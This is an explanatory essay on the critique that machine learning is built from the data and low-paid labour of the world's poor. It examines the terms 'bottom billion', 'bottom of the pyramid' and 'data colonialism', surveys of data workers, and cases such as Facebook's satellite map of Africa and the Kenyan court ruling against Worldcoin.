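# Data and labour from low-income populations in machine learning: the "bottom billion" critique

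## Who the bottom billion are, and how AI uses data and human work

Critics of the AI industry argue that companies build machine learning systems from data and low-paid work that they take from poor people, who gain little from the systems and have no way to hold the makers accountable. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. People usually have to collect, clean and label these examples before a program can use them. Technology companies send a large share of that work to lower-income countries, including India, Kenya, the Philippines and Venezuela. Some critics call the people who supply this data and work the "bottom billion", a phrase borrowed from development economics.

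### Three names for the world's poor

The phrase "bottom billion" comes from Paul Collier, an Oxford economist who works on Africa. *The Bottom Billion* (Collier, 2007) argued that most of the developing world was climbing out of poverty while about a billion people lived in countries that were falling further behind. The Center for Global Development's *Helping the Bottom Billion* (2007), a review of the book, put the number of these countries at 58 and described India and Brazil as being well on their way out of poverty. About 70% of the billion lived in sub-Saharan Africa, and the rest in places such as Haiti, Laos, Bolivia and Central Asia.

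In a talk on the book, Collier (2008) explained that a country belongs in the group because it is stuck in one or more of four traps: armed conflict, dependence on natural resources such as oil or diamonds, a landlocked position, and bad government. Slow growth alone does not qualify a country. By the millennium, Collier said, the gap between the average citizen of these countries and that of the rest of the developing world was five to one and widening by 5% a year.

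Collier placed the main struggle inside the poor countries, between reformers and the people who profit from bad government, and did not blame the rich world for most of these countries' problems. He thought the picture of a noble developing world facing a "rapacious rich world" had got in the way of clear thinking. He described mining executives who fly in and bribe a minister, but his remedy was international standards that local reformers could rally around. Critics who use "bottom billion" to accuse foreign technology companies are therefore using Collier's term without most of his diagnosis.

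The similar phrase "the bottom of the pyramid" has a different meaning. In *The fortune at the bottom of the pyramid*, Prahalad and Hart (2002) told managers of multinational companies that the world's four billion poorest people were a market worth trillions of dollars. Their model case was Hindustan Lever, Unilever's Indian subsidiary, which changed the formula, price and distribution of a detergent so that poor households would buy it. Prahalad and Hart called this approach "inclusive capitalism" and expected it to lift billions out of poverty. They defined the four billion as people with incomes below $1,500 a year, adjusted for local prices. In his later book, also called *The Fortune at the Bottom of the Pyramid*, Prahalad described the same four billion as living on less than $2 a day, or about $730 a year, so the boundary is approximate.

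"Global South" is looser than either. Writers on data work use it for whole regions. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a study by the Aapti Institute for the German development agency GIZ, for example, lists Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia and Latin America.

The three terms refer to different people. Collier's bottom billion is everyone who lives in a country stuck in poverty, so it includes a prosperous merchant in Haiti but not a farm labourer in India who lives on a dollar a day. The labourer is still at the bottom of Prahalad's pyramid and lives in the Global South.

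Writers on technology took up both of the older phrases. Birhane (2020), in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, wrote that Western technology companies present their African ventures as efforts to "liberate the bottom billion", and compared those ventures to colonial rule. Birhane names Facebook, Google, Uber and Netflix just before this but cites no source in which any of them used the phrase, so the passage is better evidence of critics' impressions of the industry than of the industry's own language. Arora (2016), in *The Bottom of the Data Pyramid*, adapted Prahalad's phrase to describe poor people whose lives governments and companies now record in databases, and objected that people too easily mistake such projects for empowerment. Neither author is referring to Collier's 58 countries, and in arguments about AI "bottom billion" usually means the world's poor in general.

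### How a chatbot comes to speak Swahili

The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* from UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, describes MkulimaGPT, a chatbot for farmers in Tanzania. A farmer sends a photograph of a plant through a messaging app, and the chatbot offers a diagnosis and guides the farmer through the treatment. Its developers didn't have enough training data in local languages, so they obtained money from a charitable foundation to collect some. A developer starting from nothing on a similar chatbot, one that advises maize farmers in Swahili, would go through roughly these steps.

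The developer first collects Swahili text in bulk, recordings of people speaking, and photographs of healthy and diseased maize. Some of this is already on the web, in news stories and forum posts, and the developer copies it. The rest has to be created for the project. Data subjects are the people a piece of data is about or comes from. Here they are the people who wrote the posts, whose voices were recorded, or whose fields were photographed, and they may not know that the chatbot exists.

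The next step is to clean the material by removing duplicates, broken files and pages in the wrong language. Software does much of this and people do the rest. People paid to collect, label, rate, check or moderate data are called data workers. They may also have helped collect the material. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022), a study of three online task platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing firm in Argentina, found that platform workers looked up the addresses and telephone numbers of American companies for a few cents a task.

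Next, people annotate the data by adding labels, corrections or ratings for the model to learn from. When a farmer writes that the leaves have yellow streaks, an annotator might mark the message as a request for a diagnosis and tag the crop and the symptom. Other annotators outline the damaged part of a leaf in a photograph or type out a voice message. The work can be very slow. According to UNCTAD, a single hour of medical video takes about 800 hours to annotate. Annotation can also require expertise. Agricultural specialists labelled thousands of plant images for Tumaini, an app that diagnoses banana diseases.

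The client usually decides what the labels are. Miceli and Posada read 210 sets of instructions for such tasks and found that they mostly reflected the client's view of the world. One platform asked Latin American workers to sort faces into racial groups that many of the workers thought made sense only in the United States. Even when a client let workers choose the labels, it set limits. Staff in Buenos Aires had to name vehicles in "neutral" Spanish, without their own idioms, and argued over which words the client would accept. A Swahili project would have to decide whether its farmers speak like people in Dar es Salaam or in Nairobi.

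Once the data is ready, engineers train a language model by having it repeatedly predict the next word across all the collected text and adjusting its internal numbers whenever it is wrong. The trained model can continue a passage of Swahili but does not yet behave like an adviser, so the developer pays people to write sample conversations. UNCTAD notes that human trainers for ChatGPT played both the user and the assistant.

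Preference rating refines how the chatbot answers. The chatbot produces several replies to the same question about yellow streaks, and a data worker ranks them from best to worst. A second program learns to predict the rankings, and engineers then train the chatbot to produce replies that this program scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The results depend on what the raters know, because someone who knows Swahili but not maize may well rank a fluent but wrong answer above a clumsy but correct one.

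People continue to work on a chatbot after its release. Users send abuse, sexual material or descriptions of violence, and the chatbot may produce some too. Software flags suspect messages, and content moderators decide whether each one breaks a rule. At Access Afya, a health service that uses a chatbot to sort patients by urgency, clinicians approve each of its suggestions before a patient sees it. Models also become outdated or receive questions that nobody foresaw, and GIZ describes the whole sequence as a cycle in which people repeatedly correct the system. The farmer's own photographs and questions may go into the next round. She is then both a data subject and an unpaid producer of data, much like internet users who pick out traffic lights to prove that they are human. Developers can automate some of this work, but according to UNCTAD many of the tasks still require human judgment.

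### When the worker is also the data

Some people are data workers and data subjects at the same time. One of the Venezuelan platforms that Miceli and Posada studied paid workers to photograph themselves in set poses, or to photograph family members, including children, and to enter each person's age and gender. Another task offered $2.50 for a picture of the worker's glasses prescription. Workers liked these jobs because they paid better than the others, and the researchers judged that financial need outweighed any privacy concerns. GIZ reports a similar scheme in the United States, where Uber invites its drivers to earn extra money by recording voice samples and uploading images.

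In the Argentine case, a large e-commerce company wanted software to detect forged identity documents. The outsourcing firm had its staff photograph their own documents and those of their relatives, then alter the names, addresses and portraits to make fakes. The workers signed a consent form, and the firm built an interface with extra security to hold the images. Some of the staff were still uneasy, and their managers had to reassure them without saying much about the purpose, because the firm had signed a confidentiality agreement with the client.

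The relatives in those pictures show how the two roles differ, because they were data subjects but not data workers. They had no job at the firm, and whatever say they had came through a family member who needed the wage. Data workers typically complain about pay, hours, safety or dismissal, and the natural place to take those complaints is whoever gives out the work. A data subject's complaint is about consent and what is later done with the data, often by a company the person has never dealt with.

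### Who is in the poorest billion, and who is not

Many data workers do not fit the usual image of the "bottom billion". Prahalad and Hart described the people at the base of their pyramid as living mostly in villages and slums, with little or no formal schooling, whereas surveys of data workers find nearly the opposite.

The largest of them, a 2018 International Labour Organization survey, covered 3,500 platform workers in 75 countries. *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) reports that 37% of those workers had a bachelor's degree and another 20% a graduate degree. The paper's own survey, run on two platforms in 2024, found that 409 of 671 Egyptian respondents (61%) held a bachelor of science or a technical degree. By a wider count, 496 had at least a bachelor's degree of some kind, which is 74%, though the paper prints 70%. The respondents were mostly young men, and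 they lived mainly in Cairo and Alexandria.

In Kenya, WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) found that respondents were about 27 on average and that most had finished a bachelor's degree. The survey had only 57 respondents, all volunteers, and took place during mass layoffs. UNCTAD cites a 2022 survey in India and Kenya that found science and engineering graduates doing simple image and text annotation. AFP (2025) reports the sociologist Antonio Casilli's finding that labellers are generally between 18 and 30 and earn little for their level of education. Casilli also co-wrote the Egyptian study, so the two are hardly independent sources. At the top end of this work, the Pulitzer Center describes "AI tutors" with graduate degrees in subjects from physics to comparative literature.

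None of these samples represents data workers as a whole. The Egyptian researchers, for instance, posted their questionnaire as a task on the platforms, so they missed people who work in outsourcing firms' offices. But the surveys all point the same way, and the samples would have to be very skewed to hide a workforce of people who never finished school.

There are exceptions. The Argentine firm practised "impact sourcing", deliberately hiring people from poor and marginalised groups and selling their work at lower prices. Rani, Gobel and Dhir (2024) note that outsourcing firms in developing countries aim to employ people from disadvantaged groups as well as young graduates. UN News (2026) reports that many rural residents in India, particularly women, also do this work.

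A degree doesn't guarantee that someone will avoid poverty either. In the Egyptian survey, 47% of households had total incomes below 8,000 Egyptian pounds a month, about $169. For a family of four, $169 a month is $1.40 per person per day at the market exchange rate, although the money buys more in Egypt than in the United States. Whether someone belongs to the bottom billion also depends on the country. Collier used the elections in Nigeria and Kenya to illustrate politics in a bottom-billion society, so a Nairobi graduate who labels images lives in one of his countries but isn't among its poorest people.

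The poorest people are more likely to be data subjects than annotators. Birhane points to Facebook's project to map where people live across most of Africa from satellite images, which covers households whether or not anyone in them has ever been online, and to lenders who judge borrowers by their phone records. Researchers can learn very little about the people mapped by studying annotators' wages, or about annotators by studying phone-based lending, so evidence that companies wrong one group does not show that they wrong the other.

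Some people leave hardly any trace in the data. A farmer who has never posted anything in Swahili contributes nothing to the text a Swahili chatbot learns from. Arora describes how India's national identity scheme, which officials promoted as a service to the poor, had trouble registering them. Scanners rejected the worn fingertips of farmers and construction workers, and cataracts, common among the poor, spoiled iris scans. Homeless people in Delhi often needed a social worker to speak for them and a technician willing to try the scan again.

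## The argument that machine learning follows a neo-liberal pattern

Scholars of communication, development and computing each worked out parts of the complaint that AI companies build their products from poor people's data and cheap work. The complaint has no founding text. Couldry and Mejias (2021), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, survey one branch of this writing, which they trace to a 2010 conference paper on "postcolonial computing". They remark that scholars in this branch come from separate groups that have had rather little contact with each other. Together, the parts form an argument with five premises.

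1. Machine learning needs data and human judgement in bulk.
2. Much of both comes from people with little bargaining power, on terms that firms set.
3. The value of the finished systems, and control over them, end up elsewhere.
4. Outsourcing and the language of empowerment keep public protection and legal liability away from the firms that profit.
5. The people affected have no forum to which the makers must answer.

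The conclusion is that the pattern is unjust and that it is no accident.

All five premises are descriptive, so someone could accept them all and still ask why the pattern is unjust. The argument needs a further assumption, mostly left unstated, that is roughly that it is wrong to profit from people who had no say in the terms and have no means of complaint. "No accident" is also ambiguous. It could mean that companies planned the arrangement, or only that they benefit from it and so have reason to keep it going. The weaker claim is much easier to support. *AI for social good and the corporate capture of global development* (Iazzolino and Stremlau, 2024) makes a similar claim, describing a loose group of corporations, international organisations and foundations that do not always share goals or motives but together shape policy in the companies' favour.

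### Which authors hold which premises

Premise 1 gets the least attention because most of the writers take it for granted. *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development* (Chan, Okolo and colleagues, 2021) does cite a 2019 industry estimate that collecting, cleaning and labelling data made up over 80% of the work in a machine learning project. The estimate is old for this field, and how much human labour AI still needs is an open question.

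Premise 2 has a version about data and a version about labour. Birhane holds the data version and objects to phrases such as "data mining" and "data rich continent" because they treat people as raw material that anyone may collect. Karen Hao, the journalist who wrote *Empire of AI*, makes a similar complaint in an interview that the AI Now Institute published ahead of the 2026 India AI Impact Summit. Hao has some sympathy for governments that accept the "data rich" label, because a country that wants influence but lacks capital has little to offer except its people, minerals and data. For the labour version, Chan and colleagues describe Amazon Mechanical Turk, a microtask platform (a website that offers small paid tasks to people it treats as self-employed). Clients set the price, which can be as low as one cent, and may reject finished work.

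Nearly everyone holds premise 3. Mann (2017) states it most carefully in *Left to Other Peoples’ Devices?*, a study of "data for development", the use of phone records and other digital traces in aid work. For instance, the telecom company Orange opened call records from Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal to international researchers and charities. Mann argues that when data goes abroad for analysis, African countries lose money and also the chance to learn how to do the analysis. Mann calls the result a kind of industrial policy that supports foreign firms. Chan and colleagues offer cruder evidence, comparing the roughly $8 a day that workers earned at the labelling company Samasource with the $19 million that the company made in 2019. This comparison cannot show how much of the value the workers received, because it doesn't include the number of workers or the company's costs.

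Premise 4 is the main concern of Arora and of Iazzolino and Stremlau, and Mann and Birhane share it. Birhane's discussion of lending apps in Kenya is the clearest source for premise 5. Two of the most prominent apps, Branch and Tala, operate from California, and Birhane argues that loose regulation and a lack of transparency make their effects hard to challenge. Iazzolino and Stremlau add that when governments and technology firms negotiate, they tend to talk about results and leave accountability for later.

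None of these authors defends the whole argument. Birhane comes closest but writes about data subjects and hardly mentions annotators. Chan and colleagues cover annotators but say little about the language of development and aid. Anyone who wants to defend all five premises has to combine work on data subjects with work on data workers.

### What "neo-liberal" means

"Neo-liberal" most commonly describes the economic policies that many poor countries adopted in the 1980s, which reduced the state's role in the economy and were supposed to let markets take it over. According to Iazzolino and Stremlau, the main policies were selling public assets, cutting regulation and social spending, ending subsidies and price controls, opening borders to trade and devaluing currencies.

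Arora uses "neo-liberal" in a different sense, for an outlook in which the poor become customers and businesspeople rather than people to whom a government owes services. Arora calls Prahalad, who promoted selling to the "bottom of the pyramid", a "neoliberal guru", and calls the whole approach "marketizing the poor". The approach had spread by 2011, when researchers had counted 439 such ventures in nine sub-Saharan countries, in fields from health to energy.

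Anita Gurumurthy uses the term "neoliberal" most loosely. In a 2020 keynote, which also appears in much the same words on the website Bot Populi, she blames "neoliberal data culture" for a gold rush in which large corporations gain control of small Asian farms. "Capitalist" could replace "neoliberal" here with little loss of meaning.

Premise 4 is testable only if the word means more than that. An arrangement can reasonably be called neo-liberal when private firms take over something a public body would otherwise provide or guarantee, when supporters justify this as empowering the people served, and when the rules that protect those people then do not apply to the firm that profits. A project can easily have the first two features without the third, as when a company sells cheap water pumps to villages and obeys consumer law.

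### Does the language of empowerment keep regulation away?

There is good evidence that companies describe commercial projects as help for the poor. Arora quotes a Unilever representative on the firm's hygiene campaigns in Africa: "when we are talking about toothpaste, it happens to be Close-Up". Iazzolino and Stremlau carried out more than 30 interviews between 2017 and 2022, mainly about Kenya, Rwanda and South Africa. An executive at a large technology company told them that expanding internet access, including through a free service, would provide "a more stable platform to access their services". A former research director said that a company might build a flood forecasting model for a government as an "entry point", and can then sell it cloud computing once officials have seen how well the model works.

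These interviewees are anonymous, and a commercial motive does not make a flood forecast less useful to the people downstream. Arora thinks the charitable language weakens public protection, because opposing a project for the poor comes to look like opposing the poor. Mann reports that humanitarian uses of data fell outside European and American privacy rules, which left much of the field unregulated, though that was before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. According to an essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the large technology companies had so much influence in Delhi that no one in the city's technology policy circles could avoid it.

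An interview by Iazzolino and Stremlau complicates this argument. A consultant told them that Indian officials agree that ethics and governance matter but want an application to reach farmers first. If so, the officials are setting their own priorities, and their choice may be defensible. Some countries have also strengthened data protection. South Africa passed a law that requires firms to ask for consent again before they put personal data to a new use. Nigeria, Rwanda, Ethiopia and Senegal have taken up "digital sovereignty", with measures that include laws requiring firms to store some data inside the country. These storage laws do more to increase a government's control over data than to help the citizens whom the data describes, but they hardly suggest that the state is withdrawing.

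The best evidence for premise 4 is probably the case of Net1, the company that South Africa's government hired to pay out welfare grants. According to Mann, Net1 used the recipients' data for marketing and to arrange private credit, airtime and electricity payments. A court ordered the company to stop, but it had ignored the order at the time of Mann's article. The recipients needed the grants, so they could not simply go elsewhere. But the government was still paying the grants and a court had ruled for the recipients, so the state had not abandoned them to the market. The problem was that the ruling was not enforced. Governments also have an ordinary reason to make such contracts, which is to save money. Iazzolino and Stremlau note that routing the South African grants through commercial bank accounts almost halved the cost of delivering them.

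Chan and colleagues point out that American platform workers count as independent contractors, so the federal minimum wage law does not cover them. They report a similar lack of protection for labellers in poorer countries. Courts differ on whether outsourcing shields a client from liability, and the literature on aid and phone data cannot settle the question.

Strictly speaking, "neo-liberal" is not quite the right word. Iazzolino and Stremlau contrast the 1980s, when governments sold off public assets, with the present, when the state is the technology companies' main client. Mann explicitly denies that corporations are simply bypassing states. Senior Kenyan politicians own shares in Safaricom, the dominant phone company, which has won government contracts for security and surveillance, and Mann expects corporate and state power to grow together in such cases. Mann's own term, "industrial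 policy", refers to something free-market economists usually oppose. Premise 4 is more plausible in the weaker form that governments hand public functions to technology companies faster than they build the capacity to police them.

### States and charities that collect data without a market

Aadhaar, India's national identity scheme, is a different test of the argument because the government runs it. The government planned to collect 12 billion fingerprints, 2.4 billion iris scans and 1.2 billion photographs. Enrolment was nominally voluntary, but Arora observes that people needed an Aadhaar number for welfare benefits and even for some public pilgrimages. The scheme had roots in a 1992 campaign to deport undocumented Bangladeshi immigrants. It also had a serious public purpose, since middlemen with fake identities were siphoning off welfare benefits that Arora values at about $60 billion.

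Arora includes Aadhaar among the projects that people view through a "neoliberal outlook". The connection has some basis, since Nandan Nilekani, who led the scheme, had co-founded the outsourcing company Infosys, and officials promoted it as empowerment. But the scheme was meant to make public welfare work better, and no foreign firm was using it to escape liability. If the poor had no say over the terms, their own government was responsible. Mann holds up Aadhaar as a partial model because it kept costs down by using Indian technology suppliers. Mann's main concern is that value and skills leave the country, whereas Arora worries about surveillance, which using a domestic supplier does not reduce.

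The neo-liberal label fits China even less well. Couldry and Mejias treat China and the West as the two centres of worldwide data extraction, and Birhane cites a report that Zimbabwe's government was getting facial recognition technology from China. A state that collects data to govern its population more closely is not leaving that work to the market. Iazzolino and Stremlau limit their argument to American companies because Chinese firms use very different strategies in Africa.

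Non-profit projects differ in who benefits from them. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, the crowdsourcing platform Ushahidi took four days to launch a crisis map, which used messages from the field and was meant to guide relief. The people who sent the messages had little control over the platform, but the map was intended to help them. The Danish Refugee Council worked with IBM to forecast displacement in Myanmar and Afghanistan, and a manager told Iazzolino and Stremlau that IBM took part partly to work out how to improve its model. Neither project sold the data, but IBM gained something of lasting commercial value from displaced people.

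Te Hiku Media, a non-profit Māori radio station in New Zealand, went much further in keeping control. It built speech recognition software to transcribe its archive of te reo Māori, consulted its community throughout, and decided never to give the recordings to large technology companies. Mann describes a Johannesburg taxi union that decided to run its own smartcard payment system so that it, rather than a bank, would hold passengers' data and earn money from it. In 2017 it was too early to know whether the plan would work. Still, these cases suggest that whether anyone makes a profit is a poor guide to who ends up controlling the data.

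### Two neighbouring theories

The neo-liberal argument is often mixed up with data colonialism and surveillance capitalism. Data colonialism is Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias's thesis that taking data from human life continues the colonial taking of land and resources. *Making data colonialism liveable* (Couldry and Mejias, 2019) describes a drive to acquire "territory" and resources from which economic value can be extracted. In their comparison, European powers seized land, resources and labour, and the accumulated wealth later made industrial capitalism possible. They argue that companies and governments are now seizing data on a comparable scale, which may also lead to a new form of capitalism.

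Other researchers used the phrase "data colonialism" as a metaphor in 2016, but Couldry and Mejias mean it more literally. In a 2019 talk at Harvard, Mejias called their use of the term "not really metaphorical", though he denied that data colonialism matches the violence of historical colonialism.

Surveillance capitalism is Shoshana Zuboff's name for an economy in which companies profit by recording and predicting behaviour. According to Couldry and Mejias, Zuboff sees this as a recent and deviant form of American capitalism that reform could fix. They hold a rival theory, so Zuboff might put it differently.

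| | Neo-liberal pattern | Data colonialism | Surveillance capitalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who loses | Poor people, as data subjects and as data workers | Potentially everyone, and most of all people in formerly colonised places | Mainly citizens of the United States and Europe |
| Cause | Markets and outsourcing without effective public protection | A colonial claim to the world's resources, about 500 years old | A recent distortion of American capitalism |
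| Remedy | Regulation, liability and bargaining power | Change to the whole economic and social order | Reform of particular corporations |

The differences affect which remedies would be enough. If the neo-liberal diagnosis is correct, a strong labour inspectorate and a working data protection authority would remove most of the problem. Couldry and Mejias would not be satisfied with that. They say that the most useful concept for understanding the rhetoric around big data is "coloniality", which they define as the lasting habit of treating one group's view of the world as universal reason, rather than capitalism or neo-liberalism. They therefore support premises 2 and 3 but would reject premise 4's label for the pattern.

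### Objections to the colonial comparison

Segura and Waisbord, who study media movements in Latin America, object that colonialism involved brutal physical violence and the spread of digital platforms does not. They think "data extractivism" describes the process well enough. Couldry and Mejias reply that colonial rule always used several methods, and that law and supposedly scientific record-keeping took over from force as that rule became established. They see the core of colonialism as a few people's claim that they were entitled to the world's resources.

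If colonialism is any large-scale taking that comes with a self-serving justification, as this reply implies, then the plainer word works just as well, as Segura and Waisbord say. Conquest mattered partly because it removed the option of refusing, so the comparison is most apt where people today cannot refuse either. Iazzolino and Stremlau mention people who depend on humanitarian aid, who could put their well-being or even their survival at risk by staying out of a data system. Someone in Nairobi who installs a lending app is in a weaker position than the app's owners but can still refuse.

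Comparing data collection to colonialism helps some readers see what they would otherwise have missed. A Lawfare review of *Data Grab*, a later book by Couldry and Mejias, likens them to a friend in a museum who points out that some of the ships in the pretty seascapes are slave ships. But the comparison doesn't show that the two have the same causes.

Another objection is that the theory covers too many people. Couldry and Mejias hold that data colonialism can happen wherever there is human life to record. *Critiques of Data Colonialism* raises the concern that this obscures the difference between a Western consumer and someone who produces data for a wage in a post-colonial state. Couldry and Mejias acknowledge that the results are particularly bad in places with a colonial past. But a theory that applies to a Londoner with a smartphone cannot by itself explain what is distinctive about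 the treatment of the poor, so critics who speak of the "bottom billion" need a more specific explanation.

Several writers think the theory neglects local governments and companies. Calzati's *Decolonising “Data Colonialism”* (2021) calls the theory's idea of colonialism essentialist and criticises its treatment of China in particular. Milan and Treré, who endorse the idea of data colonialism, warn against "universalism" and want scholars to treat the South as many different places. Couldry and Mejias answer that a general theory is needed to oppose data collection because companies and governments promote it in much the same terms almost everywhere. They add that this doesn't commit them to thinking it turns out the same way everywhere. Conversations like those Iazzolino and Stremlau held with officials and companies about particular projects can supply the local detail.

 

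Birhane presents Safaricom as a case of foreigners profiting from Kenya's poor, and gives its ownership as 40% Vodafone, 25% mostly wealthy foreign investors and 35% the Kenyan government. The company made $620 million in 2019, which Birhane says went into dividends. If it paid out the full sum, about $217 million went to the Kenyan state. Most of the profit did leave the country, but a government that earns this much from a company is also unlikely to regulate it strictly. Describing the case only in terms of a foreign power and its victims leaves out this conflict of interest. Valente and Grohmann (2024), in *Critical data studies with Latin America*, look for a subtler account in the region's own social thought, including dependency theory, which explains poverty by poor economies' subordinate place in world trade.

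The last common objection concerns agency, people's ability to act for themselves. Antonio Casilli, the sociologist who co-wrote the survey of Egyptian data workers, warned in 2017 against treating every unequal relation between countries as colonial. As Couldry and Mejias report the argument, crude colonial comparisons place formerly colonised countries "outside change and agency", as if they could only be victims. Couldry and Mejias accept the warning and say that resistance always depends on local conditions.

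There is plenty of evidence that people resist. When IBM's researchers in Nairobi considered using face recognition to record school attendance, head teachers opposed it because their funding depended on the number of pupils, and the pupils compared it to surveillance. Many Nigerians have refused to register their SIM cards. Arora adds that poor people, like everyone else, go online largely to flirt, play games and watch videos, which the companies rarely mention in their brochures and their critics rarely discuss. This evidence does not refute premise 2, since people with little bargaining power can still sometimes refuse, but it counts against any version of the argument in which the outcome is inevitable.

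### A business model, not a technology

Birhane says the target is a business model of the big technology monopolies, not AI in general or even AI from the West. Good data could improve health care and schools, and could expose inequalities between men and women in Ethiopia that nobody has yet mapped. Birhane welcomes, for example, a model that the Kenyan researcher Wayua and her team developed to detect early disease in cassava plants. Birhane objects to tools that are brought in without regard for local conditions and crowd out local products. Nigeria imports 90% of the software it uses, according to a source Birhane quotes.

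Arora, Chan and colleagues, and Hao mostly object to the terms on which poor people and countries take part in machine learning, and they disagree about which terms would be better. Arora wants poor users involved from the first stages of design, along with stronger institutions to protect privacy. Chan and colleagues want poorer countries to move from labelling data to building models. They recommend the approach South Korea used to develop its electronics industry, in which the state invested in skills, subsidised domestic firms and restricted foreign ones until the domestic firms could compete. They admit that this approach has failed in countries without enough skilled people or a capable government. Hao thinks that countries other than the United States and China should build small, specialised systems for their own problems instead of trying to copy Silicon Valley's large models.

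## When collecting data from poor people is extraction

Data extraction means taking people's data on terms they had no say in, for uses they do not control and gain little from. Few real cases meet every part of this definition, so it helps to split it into four questions.

- Was consent informed, and free of pressing need?
- Do the people who supplied the data benefit from its use?
- Can they control what happens to the data later?
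- Could they have refused without losing something they had a right to?

The High Court of Kenya gave a usable standard for informed consent in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025). People must know what data a company is collecting, why, how it will use and share the data, what the risks are, and that they can withdraw.

"Free of pressing need" is harder to apply. Paying a hungry person a fair price for a photograph does not in itself wrong her, and a rule that cancelled every agreement made out of need would also cancel most employment contracts. Need matters when a buyer uses it to get terms that anyone with some savings would reject. The question about refusal needs a similar limit, because missing out on a gift by refusing is different from losing a pension.

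Whether collecting data is extraction depends on consent, benefit and control together. Many countries require residents to fill in the census, so residents can't freely consent or refuse. Yet few people would call a census extraction if the government uses it to decide where to put schools and the law keeps individual answers secret. Someone who poses for a portrait and sells it to a photo library consents freely but then has almost no control over its use. Benefit and control can partly make up for weak consent, and free consent can partly make up for a lack of benefit or control. "Extraction" is the right word when people had no real say at the start and afterwards get neither a fair return nor any control.

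### Facebook's map of Africa

In 2016, Facebook announced its satellite map of Africa's population. Its stated reasons included connecting people to the internet and supporting humanitarian aid. Birhane objects that Facebook gave itself the authority to decide what counts as knowledge about where Africans live.

Individual consent is an odd standard for satellite mapping, because nobody could ask every household on a continent. The households on the map did not agree to appear on it, and they could not opt out or decide who would use it, but the same is true of households in rich suburbs. A picture of a roof also reveals much less about a family than its phone records do.

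Birhane does not identify anyone whom the map helped or harmed, but there is some evidence that maps of this general kind can help. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, used satellite-based estimates of wealth to direct cash to the poorest districts of Togo, where the last census dated from 2011 and did not cover household wealth. They note that only half of the poorest countries had completed a census in the previous ten years. In countries without a recent census, a company's map may be the only one available.

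Birhane's worry about authority is still reasonable, and how far it applies depends mostly on who has access to the map. A health ministry that can download, check and correct the map keeps much of the authority. "Extraction" would be a strong word for an open map, but it would be fair if a company kept the map to itself and used it to decide where to sell internet access.

### Iris scans for tokens in Kenya

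Worldcoin, now called World, scans people's irises with a device called the Orb and gives them a digital identity they can use to prove online that they are human. Kenya was one of its biggest early markets. Fortune (2023) reported at least 18 scanning sites there and more than 350,000 sign-ups by 2 August 2023, when the interior ministry halted the project.

Everyone who signed up received 25 of the project's cryptocurrency tokens. According to TechCabal's *Kenyans are scanning their irises in exchange for Worldcoin tokens* (2023), these were worth about 7,700 shillings ($54), while low-wage earners in Kenya made about 15,000 shillings a month before tax. A scan therefore paid about half a month's wages for a low-wage earner, although people had to sell the tokens on an exchange before they could spend the money.

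Many of the Kenyans who signed up for Worldcoin knew little about what they were selling. Citizen Digital's *Over 350,000 Kenyans sign up for Worldcoin one week after launch* describes a queue in central Nairobi that stretched from the convention centre to City Hall. One woman who had come to register said she did not know what Worldcoin was but had heard there was money. In BBC interviews quoted by The Conversation, one person in the queues said they were jobless and broke, and another said they were not worried about the data as long as the money came. The Orb operators earned a fee for each sign-up, which gave them little reason to take time to explain the project.

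Five civil society groups took the companies behind Worldcoin to court. The companies replied that participation was voluntary and informed, and that they had submitted the data protection assessment that Kenyan law requires. On 5 May 2025 Justice Roselyne Aburili ruled against the companies, finding that they had started collecting iris and face scans without valid registration, had no adequate assessment, and had shown no evidence of meeting the legal conditions for sending the data abroad. Local agents had often installed the app and accepted its terms on users' behalf. Kenya's data protection commissioner had told the companies in June 2022 to restrict their processing, but in September their lawyers wrote back that they would carry on.

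The judge also held that the tokens made the consent unfree, and wrote of "luring desperate and poor Kenyans". This is the weakest part of the ruling. The judge went from a concern that people might have felt pressured to a finding that they did not consent freely, and by that reasoning almost any payment to a poor person would be suspect. The finding about the agents is enough to show a lack of consent, because people have not agreed to terms that a stranger accepted for them.

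The other answers are mixed. People did benefit, since $54 is a lot of money to someone without a job. They could also refuse the Orb scan and be no worse off than before, although the groups that sued counted missing out on the tokens as a penalty for refusing.

Users had little control over their data. The company's privacy chief told The Straits Times, in *Queues spotted in S’pore as people get their eyes scanned for cryptocurrency*, that the Orb deletes each scan after verification and that the company keeps only a code. But CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, writes that Worldcoin did not disclose how it secured the data, which sat on Amazon servers in South Africa. Users could not check any of this, and they could hardly judge whether $54 was a fair price for data whose uses nobody had explained to them. On balance this was extraction, but people received real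 money, which makes it a milder case than critics suggest.

The court gave the companies seven days to erase the data under the commissioner's supervision. The commissioner confirmed the deletion more than eight months after the ruling, in a notice dated 20 January 2026, according to Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans’ Worldcoin biometric data* (2026). The orders gave no compensation to the people who had queued. They also allow Worldcoin to return if it registers properly, carries out a proper assessment and stops using cryptocurrency to obtain consent.

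Nora Mbagathi, director of the Katiba Institute, one of the five groups, said that companies treat Africans as an "extractable data source" and called the deletion a big step. The deletion is also evidence against the strongest version of the critics' fifth premise, that the people affected have no forum to which the makers must answer. They had one in this case, but only because lawyers who had never been scanned went to court for them.

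### Faces and voices for a fee

Developers also buy photos and recordings that people make of themselves, as in the Venezuelan selfie tasks and Uber's offer to its drivers. A company that wants a robot to do housework might pay people to film themselves washing dishes or folding shirts.

Suppose a woman in Caracas films herself cooking for such a company. Her consent is better than that of most people in the Nairobi queue, because she makes the recording herself and knows what she will be paid. But she may not know what the video is for, because clients can insist on secrecy, as in the Argentine identity-document project. By the Kenyan court's standard, her consent would be informed only if she knew the purpose, the risks and who else would see the video.

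She may also be selling other people's data. If her mother walks through the kitchen on camera, the company gets images of her mother's face too, but pays only the daughter. A child on camera cannot consent.

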